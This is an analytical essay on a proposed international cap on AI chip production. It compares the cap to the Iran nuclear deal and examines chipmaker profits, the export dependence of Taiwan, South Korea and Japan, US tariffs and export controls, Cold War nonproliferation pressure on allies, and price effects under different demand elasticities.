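Iran endured years of sanctions to keep enrichment that was worth so little, presumably because its leaders valued the program for other reasons. The Christian Science Monitor's *How much is a nuclear program worth* suggested that they may have wanted to show other countries that the Islamic Republic could defy sanctions and hostility, or to have the capacity to build a weapon whatever the cost. A program that alarms other governments is also useful in bargaining with them. Torbati reported in *Iran's Nuclear Programme Entails Huge Costs, Few Benefits* that Vaez and Sadjadpour thought the program was too bound up with pride and sunk costs for Iran simply to abandon it.

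This is a good objection to the claim that Iran would lose little by giving up the program. Strictly, a government that accepts $100 billion in losses to keep something must value it at more than $100 billion. That inference is probably too strong, because Iran's leaders never faced a single decision to accept losses that large, and ordinary Iranians bore much of the loss. Vaez and Sadjadpour add that the government banned open media coverage of the nuclear issue, so the country never properly debated whether the program was worth it.

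More importantly, Iran kept its program, including a working plant, and the other parties accepted that it would go on enriching. It agreed to enrich on a smaller scale, so it could no longer quickly make enough material for a bomb. Iran's leaders may well have valued the whole program at more than the sanctions cost them, and the part they gave up at less than the sanctions relief. That would explain why they held out for so long and then signed.

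A country limited to 5,060 centrifuges still enriches uranium, so it keeps much of its prestige. A chipmaker held to 80 percent of its output also keeps its fabs and its reputation, but at unchanged prices it loses a fifth of its revenue.

### What the chipmakers earn

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, according to Market Business News, and its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, was 58.7 percent (박 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). The three big memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, did even better.

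SK Hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80 percent. Its operating profit was $62.8 billion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). ANI's *Samsung Electronics posts record USD 80.19 billion operating profit* (2026) gives the figures for Samsung's chip division, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) gives those for Micron, whose quarter ended on 3 September.

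| Company | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Signs of AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 59% | 68% of revenue from high-performance computing |
| SK Hynix | About $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% | Growth led by server memory and HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory |
| Samsung, chip division | About $110 billion | About $80 billion | 72% | HBM4 revenue more than tripled in one quarter |
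| Micron | $54.2 billion | $43.8 billion | 81% | 63% of revenue from its cloud and data-center units |

The four companies made about $214 billion in operating profit in roughly three months, about twice Vaez and Sadjadpour's minimum estimate of Iran's losses over the life of its nuclear program. A cap on AI chips would not put all of that profit at risk, because TSMC's high-performance category is broader than AI and data centers buy memory for many purposes besides AI. The 63 percent for Micron is the sum of two business units listed in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026), and is best treated as an upper limit on AI's direct share. Phones and cars account for more than a third of Micron's sales.

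How much a cap would cost depends mostly on where governments set it. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that TSMC expected its revenue to grow by slightly more than 40 percent in 2026. If governments had frozen its sales at the 2025 level, TSMC would have lost more than a quarter of the revenue it expected for 2026, or about $50 billion.

Even a milder limit, such as a 10 percent cut in the high-performance category alone, would reduce revenue by about $3.2 billion a quarter, or $12.7 billion a year, at unchanged prices. That is a little less than Iran would earn in a year from an extra million barrels of oil a day at $40 a barrel. Most of the lost revenue would come out of profit, because a fab's buildings and machines cost the same whether or not they are busy. But a cap would change prices, and higher prices could make up some or all of the loss.

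These are boom-year profits, and memory is a cyclical business. Samsung's operating profit was 783 percent higher than a year earlier, and SK Hynix's was 632 percent higher. Micron's operating margin was 32 percent a year earlier. A fair payment based on 2025 profits would have been a small fraction of what the memory makers could claim based on 2026 profits. The companies would want to use 2026 as the baseline, while the payers would want to use 2025.

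The chipmakers have also committed large sums to growth. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. Samsung planned to invest 76.8 trillion won, about $57.5 billion, in chips over the year. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports that Micron spent $27.4 billion in its 2026 fiscal year and expects to spend about $25 billion in the next six months, partly on clean rooms that will not be ready until late 2028 or after. A cap at today's level would not reduce current sales, but it would remove the justification for much of this spending.

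Memory chip makers have already sold much of their future output. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and expects memory to stay in short supply through 2030. Samsung has sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2027 and is seeking commitments for 60 to 70 percent of its manufacturing capacity through 2030. Micron has contracts for most of its high-bandwidth memory for 2027. A cap that took effect next year would cut into orders the companies have promised to fill, whereas Iran's enrichment plant had no comparable orders.

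### What the producing countries depend on

In November 2026, South Korea exported $63 billion worth of chips, 51.8 percent of its exports that month (박, 2026, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*). A year earlier the share was about 28 percent. The country's exports equal about half of its GDP (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom*), so at November's share, chip exports would equal roughly a quarter of GDP. That somewhat overstates the country's dependence on chips, because exports include the cost of imported machinery and materials and November was a record month. Higher memory prices also account for part of the rise from a year earlier.

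The South Korean government has a direct interest in these profits because it taxes them. In the third quarter, Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix together made about 190 trillion won in operating profit. Each ten percentage points of tax on a quarterly profit of that size brings in about 19 trillion won, or $14 billion. Chips supplied about 99 percent of Samsung's operating profit, while its phone, television and appliance business lost money.

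The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026) reported that the Bank of Korea had raised its 2027 growth forecast from 2.9 to 4.1 percent. Park Sang-hyun, an economist quoted in the article, thought chip exports were unlikely to suffer badly unless AI investment slowed sharply or the US-China technology conflict got much worse. A production cap would deliberately cause the kind of slowdown he was worried about.

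Seoul has also made the industry central to its plans. EFE's *Exportaciones surcoreanas logran 121.640 millones de dólares en noviembre debido a chips* (2026) describes three "megaprojects" announced in June, with at least $947 billion of investment in chips, data centers and physical AI (robots and other machines run by AI). One company has already begun building a data center complex worth up to $90 billion.

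Taiwan's government expects the economy to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate in almost half a century. Exports in the first ten months reached $758 billion, 47.7 percent more than a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PBI del 13,28% en 2026* (2026). TSMC's sales come to a little under a fifth of Taiwan's exports over the first nine months, judging from its quarterly results. Taiwan depends on AI for more than that, because Foxconn and others also export the servers that hold the chips. The value of those server exports overstates what Taiwan earns, because much of a server's price goes to Nvidia and the memory makers.

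Wagner (2026), in *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren*, reports that Taiwan's statisticians included stricter American AI rules and export controls among the uncertainties in their forecast for 2027, when they expect growth to fall to 6.51 percent. In October, as calls for the American AI companies to slow down were growing, The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quoted the analyst Zavier Wong, who said chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers began to pace their spending.

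Japan's stake is different, because its companies mostly supply other companies' fabs. A limit on the number of wafers fabs process would cut sales of silicon wafers and chemicals roughly in proportion. Equipment makers would be hit harder, because they sell mainly to fabs that are expanding or moving to a newer process, and a fab that can't raise its output has much less reason to do either. TSMC, Samsung and Micron are together investing around $145 billion a year, and a cap could reduce that drastically even if it left current output unchanged.

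Japanese suppliers would also have a weaker claim on any gains from scarcity. If a cap made accelerators more expensive, the extra money would go first to Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers, and Japanese suppliers would get a share only by negotiating higher prices. A compensation plan based on lost chip sales could leave out Japan's equipment industry and, within Japan, cover only Micron's memory plants.

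### The silicon shield

Taiwan has one more reason to object to a cap. Many people there believe that the island's fabs help protect it from China, an idea known as the silicon shield. Hsu and Reynolds (2024), in *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, describe it as deterrence, because an attack on Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips and damage economies everywhere, including China's. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) stresses that American dependence on Taiwan's advanced chips gives the United States a strong interest in the island's security. That interest matters more because Taiwan has no formal defense treaty with the United States.

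The claim is hard to test. China has not attacked Taiwan, but it might have held back for military or political reasons unrelated to chips. Dependence can also make a place more contested. Hsu and Reynolds acknowledge that American reliance on TSMC is itself a security problem for both Taipei and Washington.

The shield could weaken even without a cap. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, backed by another $250 billion in credit from Taiwan's government. The Stimson Center reports that the administration's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. The center still expects the partnership to strengthen the shield, partly because moving production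 is slow. Only one of TSMC's six planned fabs in Arizona is running.

Hsu and Reynolds worry more about China's side. If the United States cuts China off from advanced chips entirely, they argue, Chinese companies will learn to make their own, and China will have less to lose from a war over Taiwan. They would rather the United States kept selling China chips under supervision, so that China stays dependent on them.

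If the shield works at least in part, some effects of a cap would help Taiwan. With fewer AI chips in the world, each one would matter more. MIRI's draft would also prevent countries from stockpiling chips, so a blockade would be felt sooner. And if Taiwan's quota preserved its current share of production, buyers could not easily shift their orders to new fabs elsewhere.

The larger effect is probably the opposite. Taiwan's chips protect it because other countries can't bear to lose them, and under a cap, governments would agree that the world should manage with fewer. If the United States signed such an agreement, a war that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off a supply that Washington had already chosen to restrict. The loss would still be severe, since Taiwan also makes processors for phones, computers and much else, which a cap limited to accelerators wouldn't affect. But the AI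 boom has greatly increased American dependence on Taiwan, and a cap would undo some of that increase.

How governments divided the quotas would matter as much as the total. If the United States insisted on a larger share for its own fabs, Taiwan would lose both output and protection. Even an equal percentage cut could do Taiwan some harm if it ended TSMC's expansion at home while the Arizona plants already under construction went ahead.

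Current American policy also runs counter to a cap. In January 2026, Washington formalized the Pax Silica Declaration, an agreement with partner countries to secure the supply of AI chips. Japan and South Korea have signed it, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles in a joint statement with the United States. The United States would have to explain why it now wants its partners to make fewer chips after a year of asking them to invest more in production.

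Iran, too, saw its program partly as a source of security, and the negotiators could let it keep a smaller program that it could expand later. Under a cap, Taiwan could keep all its fabs and still lose some of the protection they provide, because that protection depends on how much other countries need the chips. Paying TSMC for all its lost profits would not make up for the lost protection.

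## Pressure on allies: tariffs, export controls and security guarantees

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are under no sanctions, so Washington would have to create a penalty before it could offer to lift one. It could put tariffs on their exports, deny their fabs American machines and parts, or threaten to stop protecting them. In 2025 and 2026 the United States used tariffs and export controls on the same companies a chip cap would cover, so there is some evidence of what such pressure achieves. The pressure has changed which customers allied chipmakers serve and where they plan new fabs, but it does not appear to have reduced any ally's total chip output. For most of 2026 American officials were asking for more capacity.

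### The deal with Taiwan

In 2025 President Trump put a 20 percent tariff on most goods from Taiwan. He exempted chips while the Commerce Department investigated them under Section 232, a provision of a 1962 law that lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed on 15 percent, the rate Japan and South Korea had obtained. In return, Taiwan's companies pledged at least $250 billion in investment and its government pledged at least $250 billion in credit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*.

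The two sides also agreed in advance how a later chip tariff would work. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity duty-free. Once the fab is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. Washington had still not announced a broad chip tariff in late November, but Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that the tariff on chips above the allowance would be at most 15 percent, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*.

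Mark Li, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, calculated that TSMC could ship its entire Taiwanese export volume duty-free once 40 percent of its capacity was in the United States, as The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* reported. If *x* is the American share of TSMC's capacity, the allowance is 1.5*x* and the capacity left in Taiwan is 1 − *x*. The allowance covers all of it when:

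1.5x = 1 − x, so x = 0.4

TSMC is far below 40 percent. The U.S. capacity it plans to have by the early 2030s equals only about 10 percent of its current worldwide total, which would give it an allowance covering about a sixth of its output in Taiwan.

This formula conflicts with a production cap. A company gets a bigger allowance only by adding capacity in the United States, and if governments froze TSMC's total capacity, TSMC could add capacity in Arizona only by closing some in Taiwan.

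It is hard to tell how much the tariffs changed TSMC's plans. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened 100 percent tariffs on Taiwanese chip companies that did not build in the United States. But the companies' $250 billion includes $100 billion that TSMC had already committed, according to NDTV's *US, Taiwan Finalise Deal To Cut Tariffs, Boost Purchases Of American Goods*, and Cheng said the figure reflected existing expansion plans. The threat probably sped up some investment that TSMC's American customers already wanted. That is weak evidence about whether a similar threat could make the company shrink.

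This has the same form as the Iran bargain, on a smaller scale, since Washington imposed a penalty and then withdrew part of it in exchange for a concession. The wider trade agreement that followed in February points to a way of adding more conditions. *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR), says that preferential treatment for Taiwan's chips takes into account its "economic and national security alignment" with the United States. A future administration could decide that this alignment includes a limit on AI chips.

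In January 2026, Trump raised the tariff on South Korean goods from 15 to 25 percent after the country's parliament had failed to quickly ratify a trade pact similar to Taiwan's. *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12* (Chung and Ho, 2026) reported that after this tariff increase, Taiwan's opposition parties were widely expected to approve Taiwan's agreement. The Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, had questioned a clause that would commit Taiwan to spending at least 3 percent of GDP on defense, which it saw as interference in Taiwan's budget.

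Lutnick has also threatened Samsung and SK Hynix with chip tariffs of up to 100 percent. Their protection is weaker than TSMC's. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Washington promised Seoul chip terms no less favorable than those in any later agreement covering a comparable volume of trade. The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026), an opinion piece by a lawyer with long experience of trade disputes, argues that the promise may be hard to enforce if Washington changes its policy. It advises the companies to get binding commitments while they still have bargaining power, noting that SK Hynix held more than 56 percent of the high-bandwidth memory market in early 2026.

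### Why Washington spares the chips

A heavy chip tariff would quickly affect American buyers. The Commerce Department found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026).

The one tariff Trump did impose on advanced chips, 25 percent from January 2026, is correspondingly narrow. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026), one band covers chips with a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls within this band. The older H100 has the same processing score of 15,824 but falls outside it because its memory is slower. Chips for large American data centers, research,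 repairs, startups, consumer electronics and the public sector are exempt, so the tariff applies to hardly any of the computing power that worries supporters of a cap.

Washington came close to complaining about allied output in November 2026. After an eight-month investigation of manufacturing overcapacity, USTR (2026) found 14 economies' practices unreasonable under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. It named semiconductors as a problem sector in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion* reports that the agency accused South Korea of contributing to "a potential overcapacity crisis" in memory chips. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, objected that Seoul's support for new chip clusters was not a response to actual demand.

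USTR's written charge that an ally is building too many fabs supports a cap on AI chips less than advocates might think. USTR defines excess capacity as capacity that government support has raised above what market conditions would produce, whereas a cap would hold output below market demand. The charge is also hard to reconcile with SK Hynix's 80 percent operating margin and its expectation of shortages through 2030, though USTR could turn out to be right about later years. Greer's complaint concerns Korean subsidies and American dependence on Korean suppliers, and more memory fabs in the United States would reduce at least the dependence.

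The proposed remedy also exempts semiconductors, because Section 232 already covers them. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that USTR wants additional tariffs of up to 15 percent on goods from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, or 25 percent for Taiwan and South Korea and 20 percent for Japan if they do not keep their commitments. 聯合新聞網's *整理包／一文看懂美對台301產能過剩調查* (2026) reports that Taiwan's exemptions extend to chipmaking equipment, computer products, phones and networking gear, even though USTR devoted one of its three Taiwanese case studies to chips and TSMC's continued expansion. Hearings begin in January 2027, so none of these tariffs is in force yet. Gundermann's *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026) argues that the tariffs would hurt efforts to reduce the world's excess capacity.

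With chips exempt, the tariff threat is too small to persuade Taiwan to accept a cap. According to ABC Color's *Taiwán confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU* (2026), the proposed tariffs mainly affect farm and industrial goods that make up a little over 20 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Taiwan's exports to all countries are about $910 billion a year. If the United States buys a third of them, the exposed goods are worth about $60 billion. Raising the tariff from 15 to 25 percent would then cost Taiwanese exporters at most $6 billion a year, even if they absorbed the whole increase. A 10 percent cut in TSMC's high-performance computing sales would cost about $12.7 billion at unchanged prices, so Taiwan would lose less by paying the tariff.

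Washington could make the tariff threat large enough by including chips and servers. A government that wanted fewer AI chips in the world might not mind if they became more expensive at home. But a tariff reduces only American purchases, and while chips are scarce, buyers elsewhere would take much of what American companies stopped buying.

Tariffs are also legally uncertain. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the ones Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and much of the Section 301 work is an attempt to rebuild them. MIRI's researchers think a halt to superintelligence development may have to last for decades, so a tariff threat that American courts can cancel within a year or so is a poor way to sustain it.

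### The machines behind the fabs

Export controls reach foreign companies more directly. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment derived from it. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the Commerce Department extended the rule in December 2024 to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. The department counted chips made with American machines as American, which covers practically every chip in the world.

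Chipmakers cannot easily do without American suppliers. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all rely on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and a fab needs constant adjustments, spare parts and upgrades to keep running. But the United States controls only some of the bottlenecks, because ASML is Dutch and Japanese companies make many other essential machines.

The Netherlands and Japan help show how far allies will follow American export controls. The United States imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced similar measures in March 2023. Japan's controls, which covered 23 types of equipment, took effect in July, and the Dutch controls took effect in September. Both were weaker than the American rules because Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service advanced Chinese fabs, and neither government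 drew up an equivalent of the American list of barred companies.

Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. CSIS cites a Financial Times analysis showing that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. The prospect of controls therefore increased sales by the two allies' companies in the short run. If governments announced a chip cap months before it took effect, they would risk a similar rush to buy accelerators.

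Samsung and SK Hynix have come closer to an actual production limit, but only at their plants in China. A Biden-era exemption let them send American equipment there without separate licenses. Liu (2025), in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*, reported that the Commerce Department was ending this exemption and TSMC's from 2026, and that it intended to license shipments that kept the plants running but not ones that expanded or upgraded them. At the end of 2025, the department gave the two Korean companies approval for one year.

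Bernstein estimated that SK Hynix made about 35 percent of its DRAM, the working memory in computers, and 37 percent of its NAND, which stores data when the power is off, in China. The two companies' Chinese plants together supplied about 10 percent of the world's DRAM and 15 percent of its NAND. The United States froze the growth of a sizable part of an allied industry without needing a vote in South Korea.

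But the freeze applied to only one location and did not limit the companies' total output. They can expand in South Korea, where they plan enormous new clusters. Sanjeev Rana, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, told Liu he thought the United States ultimately wanted them to build at least some memory capacity on American soil.

Tariff threats and export controls can also work against each other. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reported in December that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had dropped plans for two NAND plants in New York, worth about $45 billion, after struggling to get American approval for equipment shipments to its plant in Dalian, China. In the same weeks, the Trump administration was threatening SK Hynix with higher tariffs if it did not build more in the United States. The cancellation may be the clearest case of American pressure reducing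 an allied company's planned capacity.

### The November 2026 rule

The latest American rule shows how quickly an allied chipmaker will comply. The Commerce Department released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its main purpose, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. It also changes what fabs must assume about their customers.

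Until then, TSMC could check a Chinese customer's design and show that it fell below the American performance limits. Now a fab must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, and containing more than a certain number of transistors, is an advanced computing chip that needs a license, unless an approved designer attests otherwise. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) quotes the rule, under which designers with a parent company in China can no longer overcome the presumption unless the US government has authorized or approved them.

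Within a day, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometers and below unless customers obtained American licenses. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which carried the report, adds that Chinese designers could generally still use older 28- and 40-nanometer processes if their chips needed no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with applicable regulations.

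The presumption also covers many chips unrelated to AI data centers, much as a cap on wafers would. Samsung and TSMC told consumer electronics makers that some shipments would stop, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, citing the Financial Times. An industry insider expected Washington to license the smartphone chips eventually. Some non-Chinese designers reportedly also had to wait while TSMC reviewed their orders.

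In October, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government would put AI servers and cutting-edge chips on its list of controlled goods, which would make unauthorized shipments of them to China a crime for the first time. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that Kung attributed the change to commitments in the trade agreement with the United States. He gave no start date, but the plan is still good evidence that Washington can get an ally to change its criminal law in return for better terms of trade.

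All of these controls restrict where chips go, but they don't necessarily reduce how many chips a fab makes. At present they probably don't, because TSMC's leading processes are in short supply and it can offer the wafers from a canceled Chinese order to another customer. Reassigning capacity may cause a few months of disruption. In a slump, the controls could well reduce output, since no other customers would be waiting.

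### Could equipment controls enforce a cap?

The Chinese plants are a possible model for using export controls to limit production. Washington could require licenses for chipmaking equipment going to Taiwan and South Korea, approve the parts needed to keep existing fabs running, and refuse machines for new ones. This would limit growth directly, whereas a tariff would depend on persuading an ally to cut output to escape the penalty. Inspectors could also count large machines far more easily than chips.

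American export controls on chipmaking tools would work slowly, since existing fabs would keep running and their engineers would find ways to get more out of them. The controls would also need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, because otherwise chipmakers would replace American machines with foreign ones wherever they could. Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and the Japanese toolmakers, but it would then be forcing four or five friendly governments to hold back an industry that all of them want to expand.

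A dispute between Japan and South Korea shows how companies get around an export control that doesn't cover production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licenses for exports to South Korea of several chemicals that chipmakers need. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis that found Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea. If a cap applied only to factories in certain countries, chipmakers would have the same reason to build elsewhere. The American rule can apply to companies abroad, and CSIS notes that no ally has a meaningful equivalent.

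Allied output did fall in one older case. Japan's memory chip makers cut production in 1987, during a trade dispute in which Washington put tariffs on Japanese goods. American chipmakers had complained that Japanese companies were selling too cheaply, so Washington wanted higher prices for a product that American companies also made. Nothing comparable has happened since the United States began restricting advanced chips in 2022.

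### Allies that gave up nuclear programs

During the Cold War, the United States successfully pressed several allies and partners to abandon nuclear weapons programs or the plants that could have supplied them. Unlike Iran, these countries depended on the United States for their defense, which makes them a closer match for today's chipmaking allies.

West Germany relied on American troops for protection against the Soviet Union. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but its leaders kept seeking a share in them. In 1957 and 1958 they discussed a joint weapons project with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle came to power in France and the project ended. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

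South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn one of its two infantry divisions. It also arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials held up financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the wider relationship was at risk. Seoul canceled the purchase in January 1976.

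The United States had to press Taiwan twice to end its nuclear weapons work. In 1977 Washington demanded that Taiwan stop work connected with plutonium separation and shut down a research reactor, which later restarted. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States with evidence that the weapons work had continued. The Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan close the reactor for good, and Taiwan did so within months. By then the United States had ended its defense treaty with Taiwan and no longer recognized its government, but it still sold Taiwan weapons and supplied fuel for its power reactors, which evidently gave it enough leverage.

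Political scientists disagree about why the pressure worked. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy uses the West German case to argue that a promise of protection is not enough, because an ally that faces a serious military threat may doubt that its protector will stay and want its own bomb as insurance. In Gerzhoy's account, the protector succeeds by threatening to abandon the ally if its program continues and promising continued protection if it stops. This works only if the ally cannot defend itself and has nobody else to turn to.

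Nicholas Miller puts more weight on timing. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that American sanctions have deterred nuclear weapons programs, despite their poor record of stopping those already under way. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology. After that, governments that depended on the United States could foresee the penalty, and most did not start weapons programs. Those that did were isolated and had less to lose, so sanctions were imposed mainly where they were likely to fail, which makes their record misleading. On this view, South Korea and Taiwan could be stopped because they had begun before the American threat was clear.

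Alexander Lanoszka is more skeptical about alliances in *Atomic Assurance* (2018). He argues that they are better at preventing nuclear programs than at ending them, and that an ally's economic and technological dependence on the United States gives Washington more influence than US troops do. South Korea's reactor financing fits this account quite well. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the same countries depended on the United States for both military protection and economic and technological support.

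South Korea's civilian nuclear industry is an even closer parallel, because here the United States restrained a lawful and useful activity. South Korea runs one of the world's largest fleets of power reactors and has built reactors abroad, but it buys its enriched uranium from other countries. In a 1992 declaration with North Korea, it promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. Under its 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it needs American consent to enrich American-supplied uranium, and can enrich it only to below 20 percent. In effect, Washington has long held an ally's enrichment at zero, a much stricter limit than the one Iran accepted in 2015.

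That position softened in November 2025. In the joint fact sheet that also contains the promise on chip tariffs, the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within the existing agreement and American law. The fact sheet did not grant permission. South Korea had promised in the same negotiations to invest $350 billion in the United States, and it appears to have used its new economic weight to reopen a limit it had disliked for years.

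### Why this may not work for chips

The nuclear programs that Washington stopped were costing their governments money. In 1976 South Korea gave up a plant it had not yet built, and in 1988 Taiwan gave up a research reactor. Chips, by contrast, made up more than half of South Korea's exports in November 2026. A threat that outweighed the value of a secret laboratory may not outweigh the value of that industry.

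The United States could also replace much of what these countries gave up. South Korea and Taiwan wanted nuclear weapons for security, and American protection served the same purpose. They needed fuel for their reactors, and American suppliers could sell it to them. Washington has no equivalent for the income from AI chips, so it would have to compensate them in some other way.

If Miller is right that pressure works mainly by deterring governments before they begin, it would be most useful for keeping advanced chipmaking out of countries that do not have it yet. But Taiwan and South Korea have spent decades building their industries. They also face nothing like the American nuclear laws of the 1970s, which set out in advance what any government would lose. Current American policy does nearly the reverse, since it offers lower tariffs to companies that build more fabs.

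Gerzhoy's combination of threat and promise works only if the threat is believable. Washington could tell Taipei that it would stop selling Taiwan weapons, or leave the island to face China alone, unless TSMC made fewer accelerators. But if China then seized or blockaded Taiwan, the United States would lose the source of most of its advanced chips, and China might gain control of the fabs. For a government worried about AI, that would be worse than an uncapped TSMC. Taiwanese leaders could work this out and refuse.

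South Korea and Japan have defense treaties with the United States and host American troops, so a threat to withdraw is easier to make there than in Taiwan. But South Korea's nuclear weapons program began when American troops were leaving. A government that expects to be abandoned wants more protection of its own, and many people in Taiwan see the chip industry as protection, a "silicon shield". Pressing Taipei harder could make it less willing to accept a limit on that industry.

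The United States and South Korea also now depend on each other. Korean companies hold more than 70 percent of the world DRAM market, according to USTR. In the 1970s South Korea supplied nothing essential to the American economy, and Washington could withhold a loan with little harm to itself.

Equipment controls avoid some of these problems, because they restrict fabs whether or not an ally gives in. But they would not secure the ally's willing cooperation, which a cap would also need. Inspectors would need access to its fabs and records, and its government would have to punish companies that cheated. Inspections in Iran also depended on the government's cooperation, which it gave partly to keep the sanctions relief it had won.

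The United States makes chips itself. In the nuclear cases it asked other countries to do without weapons it already had, and they accepted this partly because those weapons protected them. A cap on AI chips would have to include Micron and the Arizona fabs. Lutnick has said the administration wants to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. If Washington asked Taiwan to cut production while those fabs kept growing, Taipei would reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to take its industry.

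## Payment through higher prices: what past output limits did for producers

Washington would not have to rely on threats alone, because a cap on AI chips would raise their price. If the price rose far enough, companies would earn more than before despite making fewer chips. Economists call the extra profit from a limit on output a scarcity rent. Buyers would pay it, so no government would have to fund it.

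Higher prices could not have compensated Iran for capping its enrichment. The 15,000 first-generation centrifuges it switched off would have done about 13,000 units of separative work a year, far less than a thousandth of the world's total, so this did not change the world price of enrichment. A cap on AI chips, by contrast, would restrict most of the world's supply.

### The price arithmetic

The size of the price rise depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by 1 percent. Suppose *e* is the same at every price, and a cap cuts output to a fraction *q* of its old level. Then:

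new price = old price × q^(−1/e)

new revenue = old revenue × q^(1 − 1/e)

If *e* is below 1, buyers cut back so little that producers take in more money from fewer chips. If *e* is above 1, revenue falls. For a 20 percent cut, *q* is 0.8:

| Elasticity of demand | Price | Producers' revenue | Buyers' loss, as a share of their old spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | +25% | 50% |
| 1 | +25% | No change | 22% |
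| 1.5 | +16% | −7% | 14% |
| 2 | +12% | −11% | 11% |

Buyers pay more for the chips they still get and go without the rest. At an elasticity of 0.5, their loss is twice the increase in producers' revenue. Producers also save the cost of the chips they don't make, but at today's margins that is a small part of the price, so most of the difference is a net loss to buyers and producers combined.

At high elasticities, the costs saved by producing less would not make up for the lost revenue either. At an elasticity of 2, a 20 percent cut in output raises profit only if the costs that vary with output exceed 53 percent of revenue. Total operating costs are about 41 percent of revenue at TSMC and 20 percent at SK Hynix.

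Governments would probably find a freeze easier to agree on than a cut. Suppose buyers come to want twice as many chips at every price while output stays the same. Price and revenue then both rise by a factor of 2^(1/*e*). Suppose also that, without a cap, the makers could have doubled their output and sold it at the old price, doubling their revenue. The two revenues are equal only if *e* is 1. If *e* is 0.5, revenue under the freeze is four times its old level, twice what the makers would have earned by growing. If *e* is 2, it is 1.41 times its old level, 29 percent less than with growth.

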